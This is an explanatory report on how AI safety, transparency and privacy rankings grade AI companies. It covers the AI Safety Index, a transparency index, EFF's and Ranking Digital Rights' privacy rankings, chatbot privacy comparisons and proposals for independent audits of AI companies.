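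This method depends on companies agreeing to send reports. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies invited did so, but in 2025 only seven of 23 did. One company that declined said it was not an AI developer, another said its staff were too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency did not suit a company selling to businesses, although the three highest scorers also sell to businesses. The researchers scored six companies that had submitted no report, although two of them, Anthropic and DeepSeek, commented on their draft scores. Microsoft, which had taken part in 2024, declined and received no score, which spared it the risk of a low one.

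The 2025 edition still prompted some disclosure. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 16 companies that had made promises to the White House and found that, by the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about how they prevented the theft of their models. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described such measures, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index. But the two groups of companies differ, so the figures do not show how many companies started disclosing these measures.

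It will be harder to tell whether the index caused any gains in the next edition. The AI Act now requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, and the researchers matched some of their 2025 questions to the official template for it. They expect scores to rise as a result, but that rise would be mostly due to the law.

### Why the largest companies score in the middle

Five of the companies scored in 2025 belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have no incentive to be highly transparent. They rank the five fourth to eighth, but Meta is ninth by the final scores, one point behind DeepSeek.

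The five companies are in the middle partly because of which other companies were ranked. Among the nine companies scored in both years, only Mistral ranks below them. They were not clustered in the middle in 2023 either, when Meta came first and Amazon last. Amazon's score rose from 12 to 41 a few months later, as one would expect if last place had embarrassed it, but Meta's fall suggests that it was not guarding its rank.

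A simpler explanation is that large companies have more valuable methods to hide and more staff to write policies. Anthropic earned at most three of the 34 points for how it built its model, but every point for its rules on acceptable use and on how the model should behave. Such results add up to a middling score even if nobody at the company cares about the ranking. Wan and colleagues report the same pattern for the Forum's members as a group, which scored much lower than the other companies on how they built their models and slightly higher on what happens after release.

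Some of these companies do have very similar results. Anthropic and OpenAI matched on 85 of the 100 questions, while two companies with their totals would match on about 51 by chance. Amazon and Google matched on 82. Meta matched each of the other four on fewer than 70, so it reached a similar total with a somewhat different set of answers. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. Determining the companies' motives would take evidence from the people who decided what to publish, not just the scores.

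### Objections to the index

Critics can fairly say that the index rewards paperwork. In 2025 companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and those whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. Wan and colleagues accept that effort explains much of the gap, since a company can supply facts that no outsider could find, such as how it organises the teams that build its model. But the companies that write reports also seem to be more open in general. On six questions that anyone can look up the answers to, such as whether the model's weights are available to download, they averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5, a smaller gap that effort cannot explain. Bommasani and colleagues also defend company reports because they bring new information into public view, which a search cannot do.

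Companies can also learn to write for the score. In 2025 the researchers gave them a sample answer for every question, and IBM copied the format in almost all of its answers. The researchers regard this as an improvement because answers in a standard form are more direct and easier to compare. But they have acknowledged since the first edition that a measure loses value once people aim for it. IBM's lead is also open to doubt because Stanford HAI has a partnership with the company, as it has with Google. Wan and colleagues declare these partnerships and state that they did not affect the scoring. They also publish the companies' answers, so readers can check the scores.

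Each question counts equally, so a company that publishes its safety tests months late loses one point, the same as a company that does not say which technical protocols its model supports for working with other software. The researchers justify their choice of questions at length but do not defend equal weights in similar detail. The weights make little difference to the overall order. Wan and colleagues also publish averages for 15 topics, and counting each topic equally leaves the same four companies at the top and the same three at the bottom. The weights matter more to readers interested in a particular topic. On questions about how companies built their models, DeepSeek earned at least seven points and Anthropic no more than three, although Anthropic is 14 points ahead overall.

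Some companies object that they tell their business customers much more than they tell the public. The index gives no credit for this, or for what companies tell governments. Bommasani and colleagues reply that public information serves everyone and that they can verify its disclosure. They agree, however, that private disclosure has value and that a future edition could count it. Under the present rules, a company that opened its records to a trusted inspector would not raise its score unless it also told the public about it.

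A high score shows that a company discloses a lot, and the most serious misreading is to take it as proof of good conduct. A company earns the point on data workers if it states what it pays them, where they live and what protections they have, even if the pay is poor. It can earn another by publishing its policy on suing outside researchers, whatever that policy is. The index's researchers also have no access to company records to confirm companies' answers. Bommasani and colleagues say that transparency is not the same as responsibility and that companies can use it to deflect scrutiny. They think it does good only when independent auditors, outside experts and the people affected by AI can act on what companies disclose. They leave it to others, such as the compilers of the AI Safety Index, to grade safety conduct.

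## The AI Safety Index and other graded comparisons of safety practice

The AI Safety Index grades AI companies on how they handle the dangers of their models and how much they disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes it about twice a year. A panel of outside experts gives each company letter grades from A+ to F. The institute hopes that grades anyone can compare will create enough public pressure to offset companies' commercial reasons for neglecting safety.

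The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covered six companies in late 2024. The next two covered seven in July 2025 and eight in December 2025. The fourth, *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July 2026 and covered nine. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. That edition still seems to be the latest, since the institute's home page lists no newer one and a news search found none.

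### How the panel grades a company

The institute's staff choose the companies and collect the evidence, and the panel does the grading. In 2026 the staff looked for companies with highly ranked models on Arena, a public leaderboard, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral, a French company new to the index, may have been included because of the regional rule. DeepSeek had no model in the leaderboard's top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing heavily in advanced research.

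Staff then compile evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. The table gives examples from each domain, along with Anthropic's grades in 2026.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what reviewers consider | Anthropic's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, testing by outsiders before release | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks, response to serious incidents, military work | B− |
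| Safety frameworks | 4 | Measurable danger thresholds, who is responsible for enforcing them | B− |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Publishing the rules a model follows, reporting incidents to governments | B+ |

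Most of the evidence is public and comes from system cards, research papers, company policies and news reports. In April 2026 the institute also emailed each company a survey of about 35 questions on matters that companies rarely disclose. Sixteen were about whistleblowing, and others covered outside testing and the use of new models inside the company. The institute publishes the answers.

For some indicators, the evidence sheets set the companies' policies side by side. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind also uses the term but does not describe it in detail. Each reviewer decides how much such differences matter.

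The seven reviewers in 2026 included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Reviewers grade only the domains they know well. They are supposed to grade companies against fixed standards rather than against each other, but they can weight the indicators within a domain as they like.

### From six letters to one score

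An A is worth 4.0 points, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domain scores. Every domain counts equally, so the four indicators on existential safety together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

Anthropic's six domain grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but the institute published a score of 2.66. The institute probably averages the exact domain scores and rounds down only when it converts scores to letters. Anthropic's overall grade fits this explanation, because the company received a C+ (2.3) even though 2.66 is much closer to a B− (2.7). Rounding the domain scores down in the same way would also make the average of the letter grades lower than the published score, as it is for all nine companies.

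Because of this rounding, a small drop in score can lower a company's grade. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the last two editions, which took its grade from a C+ to a C. xAI failed with a score of 0.65, but 0.7 would have earned it a D−. The scores are therefore a better guide to change than the letter grades. The table compares the 2026 scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

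| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – |

Meta was the only company to improve. The top three hardly moved, and their order has not changed since at least December 2025. Google DeepMind has not regained second place since its drop in the ranking, which was the headline of the institute's July 2025 press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025).

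### Why Meta rose and xAI fell

Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The ranks exaggerate the movement, because only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth in December 2025. The domain grades show more clearly where the two companies changed.

| Domain | Meta, 2025 | Meta, 2026 | xAI, 2025 | xAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ | D | D− |
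| Current harms | D+ | D− | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C− | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ | D | F |
| Information sharing | D− | D+ | C | D |

In April 2026 Meta published a new version of its safety framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Reviewers praised the framework's analysis of how a model could cause a catastrophe, and noted that Meta had run more internal tests and allowed more external ones. Meta's grade for current harms fell, and one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. The institute had added two indicators to that domain, one on serious incidents and one on military work, so the new grade is not fully comparable with the previous one.

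Meta also answered the survey in 2026, while xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition. Answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and the answers can also supply evidence for other domains, so some of the gap between the two companies probably reflects their willingness to reply.

Reviewers had more serious complaints about xAI too. They found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, such as the lack of data on whether its models could do AI research. They also found no procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions. xAI's safety framework dates from August 2025, before the December edition, yet its grade still fell from a D+ to a D. Reviewers may have become stricter as other companies published fuller frameworks, or a small change in the average may have pushed the grade across a boundary.

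### What companies disclosed after a request or a bad grade

Five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, as saying companies initially had little or no interest in taking part. By December 2025, five companies, including xAI, were answering the survey, according to a Future of Life Institute press release (2025). Participation has grown since the index began, but not between the last two editions.

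The survey answers are the clearest case of the index itself producing disclosure. Google DeepMind has not published a whistleblowing policy, but it described one in the survey. The institute's staff rated each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, and gave zero wherever they had no information. Google averaged 5.6, almost the same as Anthropic (5.7) and OpenAI (5.4), which have both published their policies. Meta averaged 4.7, partly because of its survey answers. DeepSeek and Z.ai, which skipped the whistleblowing questions, averaged zero.

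Companies can also disclose less flattering facts in response to a survey. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished testing a model only after its staff had been using it widely for some time. It probably disclosed this in response to the survey, which included questions about both outside testing and internal use. No other company disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of new models.

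There is weaker evidence that the index caused companies to publish full policies. In the July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute called whistleblowing policies a weak spot. Only OpenAI had published its full policy, which it did after journalists revealed that the company restricted what departing employees could say about it. Anthropic had also published its policy by the 2026 edition, which is consistent with the criticism having worked.

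A new law could also explain why companies wrote or revised their whistleblowing policies. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large AI companies to give them an anonymous way to do so internally. Meta told the institute that it was drafting rules for reporting any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risks. SB 53 uses the same words, so Meta was probably preparing to comply. The provisions the institute cites do not require companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, so the index may still have influenced Anthropic's decision to publish its own.

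The new safety frameworks raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, last updated in March 2026, includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in its definition of large-scale harm. SB 53 sets a similar threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. The Future of Life Institute itself notes that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Meta and Google DeepMind updated theirs shortly before the institute sent out its 2026 survey, so the survey cannot have prompted those updates, although the previous grades might have.

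Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He may have heard this from their staff, but he has an interest in the index's success, and Axios gives no example. The institute's own list of each company's progress does not credit the index with any of it. Apart from the survey answers, the changes are therefore known to have come after the index, but not to have resulted from it.

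A published policy may also be a poor guide to how a company treats its staff. Reviewers complained that Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper but was enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising the company.

### The weakening of pause pledges

While companies were publishing longer safety frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped the most demanding promise in theirs. All four had pledged, in different forms, to pause if a model came close to a danger threshold and they did not have adequate safeguards, regardless of what other companies did.

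Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, draws on an interview with Sabina Nong, who led the index's research, to describe how AI companies' safety pledges changed. Anthropic used to promise to pause unilaterally once its models crossed certain thresholds. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it will only consider pausing if its competitors do the same. OpenAI added similar conditions, and Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their pledges altogether.

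Anthropic made the change in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The current version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, lets the company adjust its safety requirements in response to what competitors do. Both companies' stated conditions suggest that competition is the reason. Krishan does not report why Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their pledges.

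There is a real argument for such conditions, because a company that stops alone may lose customers and staff to a less careful rival, and the dangerous model may appear anyway. In Worley's example of an AI race, a company that cooperates while its rival races loses its whole investment. Tegmark accuses the companies of breaking their promises, but he told Krishan that people inside them "feel really trapped in this race". He concludes that only binding safety standards for every company can work.

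The reviewers' main reply is that conditional promises weaken one another. If each company may relax its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones, the least careful company can set the standard for all of them. A company that keeps a unilateral pledge avoids this. Employees and the public can also hold the company to a definite pledge, whereas a promise to "consider" a pause is almost impossible to break.

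In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objects that all three would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time and in a way others could verify. The companies have not defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

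Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ to a B− after its retreat, and its overall score fell by only 0.01, even though one reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Meta's framework grade also rose, OpenAI's stayed the same and Google DeepMind's fell from a C+ to a C. Reviewers rewarded Anthropic for the most detailed framework in the industry, which includes reviews by outsiders. They may have marked it down for the weaker pledge, but the improvements counted for more. A company that looked only at its grades could conclude that it can withdraw a demanding promise if it also publishes a more thorough document.

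Press coverage may be a stronger penalty than the grade. Axios made the retreat from safety pledges the headline of its story about the 2026 edition. But the index and its coverage did not stop Anthropic from changing its policy less than three months after the December edition.

### Is the panel fair?

Axios objects that the index comes from an advocacy group. The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and it chooses the reviewers. Several reviewers are also advocates, including Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

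The institute replies that it picks reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that they grade independently. It also publishes the evidence, so critics can look for mistakes or omissions. A panel of worried experts might still grade every company too harshly, which would make the letter grades unreliable but affect the companies' ranking less.

The choice of indicators is harder to defend. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. The institute organised the statement itself. The indicator counts towards information sharing, although it measures agreement with a policy rather than openness. Because reviewers choose their own weights, nobody outside the panel can tell how much it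 affects the grades.

The reviewers' freedom also makes the grades subjective. When several companies provided no evidence on whistleblowing, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the fact that no retaliation had been reported. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement among the reviewers or the average of a B and a D. The transparency index, by contrast, reported how often its two scorers agreed.

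The Future of Life Institute concedes a tension between expert discretion and consistency, but argues that discretion lets reviewers emphasise the practices they consider most critical. Choosing fixed weights, such as the transparency index's equal ones, also involves judgement. Publishing the spread of grades in each domain would help readers judge the panel's consistency without revealing who gave which grade.

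Mistral objects to the way the index treats open models, which anyone can download and modify. In a statement to Axios, it argued that its customers can build in the controls they need and that outsiders can scrutinise its models. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* records that it also told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its approach. The objection has some force, because one indicator covers protections that stop users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and these are much harder to enforce once users have their own copy. But a company with open models can still publish a safety framework or answer a survey, and Mistral did neither. Tegmark told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times".

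Comparisons with Chinese companies are also difficult because American companies often publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies work under binding rules and government standards and may see less need for promises of their own. The institute gives reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain. This helps them interpret a missing policy, but they still have to decide how much credit a company deserves for obeying the law.

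Even a fair panel would have to rely largely on what companies choose to reveal. The institute cannot verify individual claims and assumes that official reports are true. It also admits it struggles to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. Companies with good practices therefore have a reason to publish them, but a low grade does not prove that a company has poor safety practices.

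### SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, ranks companies only on their published safety frameworks. It assesses how each company identifies risks, turns them into measurable thresholds, reduces them and assigns responsibility for them. The Future of Life Institute uses the same four criteria in the safety frameworks domain of its AI Safety Index and draws on SaferAI's evidence, but its own panel sets the grades. SaferAI's approach makes it easier to compare companies on specific points, but a company could score well with a policy it does not follow.

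AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, examines what companies do to avert catastrophic risks, in more technical detail than a panel grading six broad domains. Stein-Perlman also runs AISafetyClaims.org. A project run by one person can apply standards consistently, but it depends on that person's judgement and time. The Future of Life Institute says he last updated both sites in September 2025. The institute used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research for the 2026 edition of its index, and its staff had to add the newer papers themselves.

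## Public rankings of privacy practice

Campaigners ranked technology companies on privacy long before anyone graded AI companies on safety, so the record of how companies responded is longer. In April 2011, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit funded largely by donations, published its first chart of what companies do when a government demands their users' data.

EFF's *Who Has Your Back?* (2011) gave companies gold stars for telling users about government demands for their data, disclosing how many demands they received and how they handled them, resisting excessive demands in court, and supporting better privacy laws in Congress. EFF called the chart a "race to the top" and updated it as companies improved. No company had all four stars at the start. By September, Apple and Dropbox had each gained one by joining a coalition that wanted Congress to update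 privacy law.

### EFF's stars before and after the Snowden leaks

By 2013 EFF had six criteria. *Who Has Your Back* (Cardozo, Cohn and colleagues, 2013) gave separate stars for publishing a transparency report, which counts the government demands a company receives, and for publishing the company's guidelines for police. It also added a star for requiring a warrant before handing over messages. *Who Has Your Back? 2014* (EFF, 2014) replaced the star for work in Congress with one for publicly opposing mass surveillance.

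Two of 18 companies earned every star in 2013, and nine of 26 did in 2014. These totals are not directly comparable because the companies and criteria changed between the two years. The table covers only the 18 companies that EFF reviewed in both years.

| Practice | April 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a transparency report | 7 | 15 |
| Promised to tell users about government demands | 7 | 13 |

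The second row overstates the change a little, because in 2014 EFF began to accept promises with narrow exceptions, such as emergencies.

Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency began to appear in June 2013, between the two editions. Until then the ranking had been more or less the only pressure on companies, and progress was slow. Google already published a transparency report when EFF started the ranking. Of the other ranked companies, Dropbox began publishing one in the first year, and Microsoft and Twitter in the second. Eight more began in the year of the leaks: Apple, AT&T, Comcast, Facebook, Tumblr, Verizon, WordPress and Yahoo. At the earlier pace, one or two companies might have started that year anyway, so the leaks could explain six or seven of the eight.

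EFF wrote that the policy changes were "likely a reaction" to the leaks. Comcast and Verizon had earned no stars in 2011, and neither had published figures after two more years of poor results. The government had also begun to let companies disclose limited information about national security demands, which made a report more worthwhile.

Companies that EFF had never ranked also began publishing transparency reports. Of the eight it added in 2014, five already had one, compared with 15 of the 18 it had ranked before. The ranking may explain some of that gap, but eight companies are too few to be sure. EFF also contacted all the companies before publishing, so the new ones had a chance to prepare.

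The best evidence that the ranking itself had influence is that Google changed its wording. In 2013 the company promised to notify users of legal demands "when appropriate". Cardozo and colleagues objected to that phrase and took away the half-star Google had held for notifying users. A year later Google had removed the vague phrase, and EFF restored its credit. Google would have had less reason to change the wording if it had been reacting only to the leaks.

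Apple and Yahoo each went from one star to six within a year, which suggests the ranking also helped in another way. When the leaks gave companies a motive to win back trust, EFF had already published a short list of steps they could take. In a later report that Portside republished, EFF described its 2011 criteria as "almost universally adopted" and claimed part of the credit. That seems fair, although the list had achieved much less before the leaks.

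### Ten years of Ranking Digital Rights

Ranking Digital Rights is a nonprofit project that was part of the World Benchmarking Alliance in 2025 and has since become independent. Its index covers over 300 aspects of company policy on governance, freedom of expression and privacy, which makes it much broader than EFF's. According to its *Executive Summary; 2025 Big Tech Edition* (2025), the seventh edition covered 14 companies and 43 of their services, including the voice assistants Alexa and Siri.

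In 2025, a decade after the first edition, the highest score was only 50%, earned by Microsoft, followed by Alphabet with 49% and Meta with 47%, according to Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights*. In its press release, Ranking Digital Rights (2025) described companies as stagnating and in some cases "retreating from transparency entirely". Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* (2025) reported small improvements, particularly in what the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent disclose about their governance. Ranking Digital Rights (2026) again reported uneven progress in the 2026 edition, which covered telecommunications companies.

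The length of the list may partly explain the weaker response. A company could earn a sixth of EFF's stars by publishing one document. If the 300 aspects counted equally, fixing one would raise a company's score by a third of a percentage point, which few executives would notice.

X, formerly Twitter, fell from first place to seventh between the 2022 and 2025 editions. It had earned every EFF star in 2013 and 2014. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. Its fall suggests that a company's good record gives users little protection once it has new owners who don't care about maintaining it.

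### Two comparisons of chatbots

Incogni, which JikGuard's *Does your generative AI protect your privacy?* (2025) describes as a data removal service, ranks chatbots at its own expense. It gains customers when people worry about their data, so it has a reason to score every chatbot harshly, but no obvious reason to favour one over another. It publishes its scores and weights.

Incogni's *Gen AI and LLM Data Privacy Ranking 2025* (2025) scores nine chatbots from 0 to 1 on each of 11 criteria, with 1 the worst, and multiplies each score by a weight of up to 3. The criteria cover what happens to users' conversations, how clearly the company explains this, and what other data it collects and shares. Mistral's Le Chat ranks best, followed by ChatGPT, Grok and Claude. Meta AI ranks worst, behind Gemini and Copilot.

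The weights add up to 23, and eight of those points depend on how clearly a company explains itself. This helps ChatGPT, whose privacy policy Incogni found the clearest. Claude ranked below ChatGPT and Grok, which trained on users' conversations unless users objected, even though Incogni recorded that Anthropic never trained on them. A reader wanting to know which chatbot did least with their conversations could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from the ranking.

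Incogni's *Gen AI and LLM Data Privacy Ranking 2026* covered 13 chatbots. Mistral's chatbot, now called Vibe, and ChatGPT again ranked first, with about 12 risk points each. Copilot, Meta AI and Moonshot's Kimi ranked last, with 16 or more, and Claude was among the eight in between. Microsoft and Meta scored worse partly because each has one broad privacy policy for many products, so a user of Copilot or Meta AI cannot easily tell which parts apply.

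Researchers at Stanford, whose AI institute has a partnership with Google, produced the other comparison. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its table of practices is based mainly on California's privacy law and has no scores or ranks.

The researchers concluded that all six companies train on consumers' chats by default, and that most disclose important details only in separate notices and help pages. They needed six documents to cover ChatGPT alone. Google normally keeps Gemini chats for 18 months, but keeps them for three years if its human reviewers have read them. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep at least some chats indefinitely. Microsoft was the only company to describe removing names, phone numbers and other identifying details from chats before training on them.

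### Anthropic's new terms, scored before and after

Until August 2025 Anthropic was the exception among the six. Its *Privacy Policy* (2024) allowed training on a user's chats only if the user opted in or reported a chat, or if the company flagged the chat for a safety review. Incogni's "never" was therefore already too generous.

On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train its models on the chats and coding sessions of consumers who allowed it. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented this as giving users "the choice to allow their data to be used". Existing users saw a pop-up window. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported that they had to switch off a setting to keep their chats out of training. Anthropic first gave them until 28 September to choose, then extended the deadline to 8 October. After that, they had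 to choose before they could keep using Claude.

Anthropic notified existing users, but anyone who clicked "accept" without changing the setting agreed to training. King and colleagues count this as training by default and point out that most people don't change such settings. The change covered only new or resumed chats. Anthropic also extended the time it keeps data from 30 days to five years for users who allow training.

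King and colleagues' table has five practices on which Anthropic can be scored both before and after its policy change. The last column shows the answers they published. The answers in the middle column follow from Anthropic's earlier policy and King and colleagues' description of it.

| Practice | Before August 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | No | Yes |
| Lets users keep chats out of training | Yes | Yes |
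| Keeps chats indefinitely | No | No |
| Uses chats to personalise answers | Not specified | Not specified |
| Allows users aged 13 to 18 | No | No |
| Answers that favour privacy | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

In a ranking built on these five questions, Anthropic would lose one point for the change in its default. It would still come first of the six companies, because on the same count Google and Microsoft get two points and Amazon, Meta and OpenAI get at most one each. Extending retention from 30 days to five years, about 60 times as long, would not lower its score, because the criterion covers only whether a company keeps chats forever.

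Even the answer on retention is debatable. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company takes 30 days to erase a chat after a user deletes it, and sets no such limit for chats that users leave in their history. If a chat is flagged for breaking its rules, the company keeps the chat for up to two years and the scores from its safety systems for up to seven. Users who let Anthropic train on their chats can later stop future training, but their chats remain in models it has already trained.

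The rankers also struggled to track policy changes. Incogni's 2026 edition dated the new default to a July 2026 policy update, but elsewhere on the same page still described training as opt-in. Anthropic's own change log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, lists nothing about the training default for July 2026. King and colleagues describe the change correctly in their main text but reverse it in a footnote. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) recorded it correctly one day after the announcement. She works for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. A dated archive like this gives a much better baseline than a yearly ranking.

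### Did the chatbot rankings change anything?

Incogni published its 2025 ranking in June. Two months later, Anthropic gave up the practice that had set it apart from the other companies. Incogni had ranked Claude fourth despite that practice, so Anthropic did not have a high rank to lose.

Other companies appeared to improve, although at least in Google's case Incogni may have missed an option that already existed. In 2025 Incogni listed four chatbots that did not seem to let users opt out of training: Gemini, DeepSeek, Pi and Meta AI. By 2026 the first three had a setting for it, although Gemini users who switch off training also lose their chat history. But King and colleagues credited Google with an opt-out based on documents from May 2025, the month in which Incogni collected its data. DeepSeek and Pi may really have changed, but Incogni does not explain the difference in either edition.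 Meta told users in 2026 that they could object to training but, according to Incogni, never explained how.

An opt-out is also little use if people can't find it. *AI firms use same deceptive opt-out tactics as data brokers* (2026), from the digital rights nonprofit EPIC, relays press coverage of a study by EPIC. The study found that Google, Meta and OpenAI did not clearly link their forms for opting out of data sharing from their homepages or privacy policies.

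Business customers can negotiate their contracts, and they get better terms than consumers without the help of a ranking. AI companies generally don't train on business customers' data by default, and Anthropic left its commercial customers out of the 2025 change. This suggests that bargaining power has shaped these policies more than public comparison has.

### Good policies and unseen practice

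These comparisons rely almost entirely on what companies publish about themselves, so a promise to delete chats after 30 days earns the same score whether or not the company keeps it. Users also cannot detect a broken promise by talking to the chatbot, because it is practically impossible to isolate the effect of one conversation on a model.

Incogni ran into this problem with Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft said on Google's app store that the Android app collected and shared no data, but said on Apple's that the iPhone version did both. Incogni assumed the first statement was a mistake and gave both apps the same score. If Microsoft had made the same false claim in both stores, Copilot would have received a better score.

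Journalists sometimes learn what a privacy policy leaves out. King and colleagues cite a report in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw information that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from the material.

Scores based on public documents can also be too low. Yahoo spent years fighting a surveillance demand in a secret court but was not allowed to talk about the fight until July 2013, so EFF could not give the company credit for it before then.

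The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its published promises, but that risk also gives companies a reason to promise less and to write that they "may" use data. King and colleagues take such wording to mean that the company does use the data, unless it rules the practice out. This rule is sensible for protecting users, but it gives the same mark to a company that trains on every chat and one that has only reserved the right to. To tell them apart, someone would have to examine the companies' deletion logs and training records, which neither Incogni nor the Stanford researchers could do.

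## Independent inspection of AI companies

Outsiders can check a company's private records, such as deletion logs, only if the company gives them access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits in which independent experts examine non-public information and publish their conclusions. They argue that having companies publish more would not solve the problem, because companies have good reasons to keep some details secret and outsiders need experts to interpret others.

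Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to head policy research at OpenAI. He founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to campaign for independent safety audits, as Kahn (2026) reported in January in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. AVERI aims to get auditing started, not to become the main auditor.

### What a ranking by inspectability would measure

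To rank companies by how well outsiders can inspect them, researchers would need to know what each company lets inspectors see, how much time they get, what they must keep confidential, who pays them, and whether they can publish without the company's approval. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels provide a scale for access and time.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
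|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, some internal documents | Undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Internal records, samples of training logs, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years | All models, training data, decisions and relevant staff | Collusion, tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
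| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and surprise visits to data centres | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's tests and check whether it followed its own rules before releasing a model. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible in January 2026, but Brundage and colleagues thought they might be in 2027 with heavy investment.

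The levels measure how sure an auditor can be of their conclusions, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. A ranking by inspectability would therefore reward a company for letting auditors find its faults.

Such a ranking would also have to consider how much of the company the auditors examine. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the whole company. Staff may use a riskier version of the model internally, or engineers may loosen a filter a week after the audit. A company may also protect its public product well but its training computers badly.

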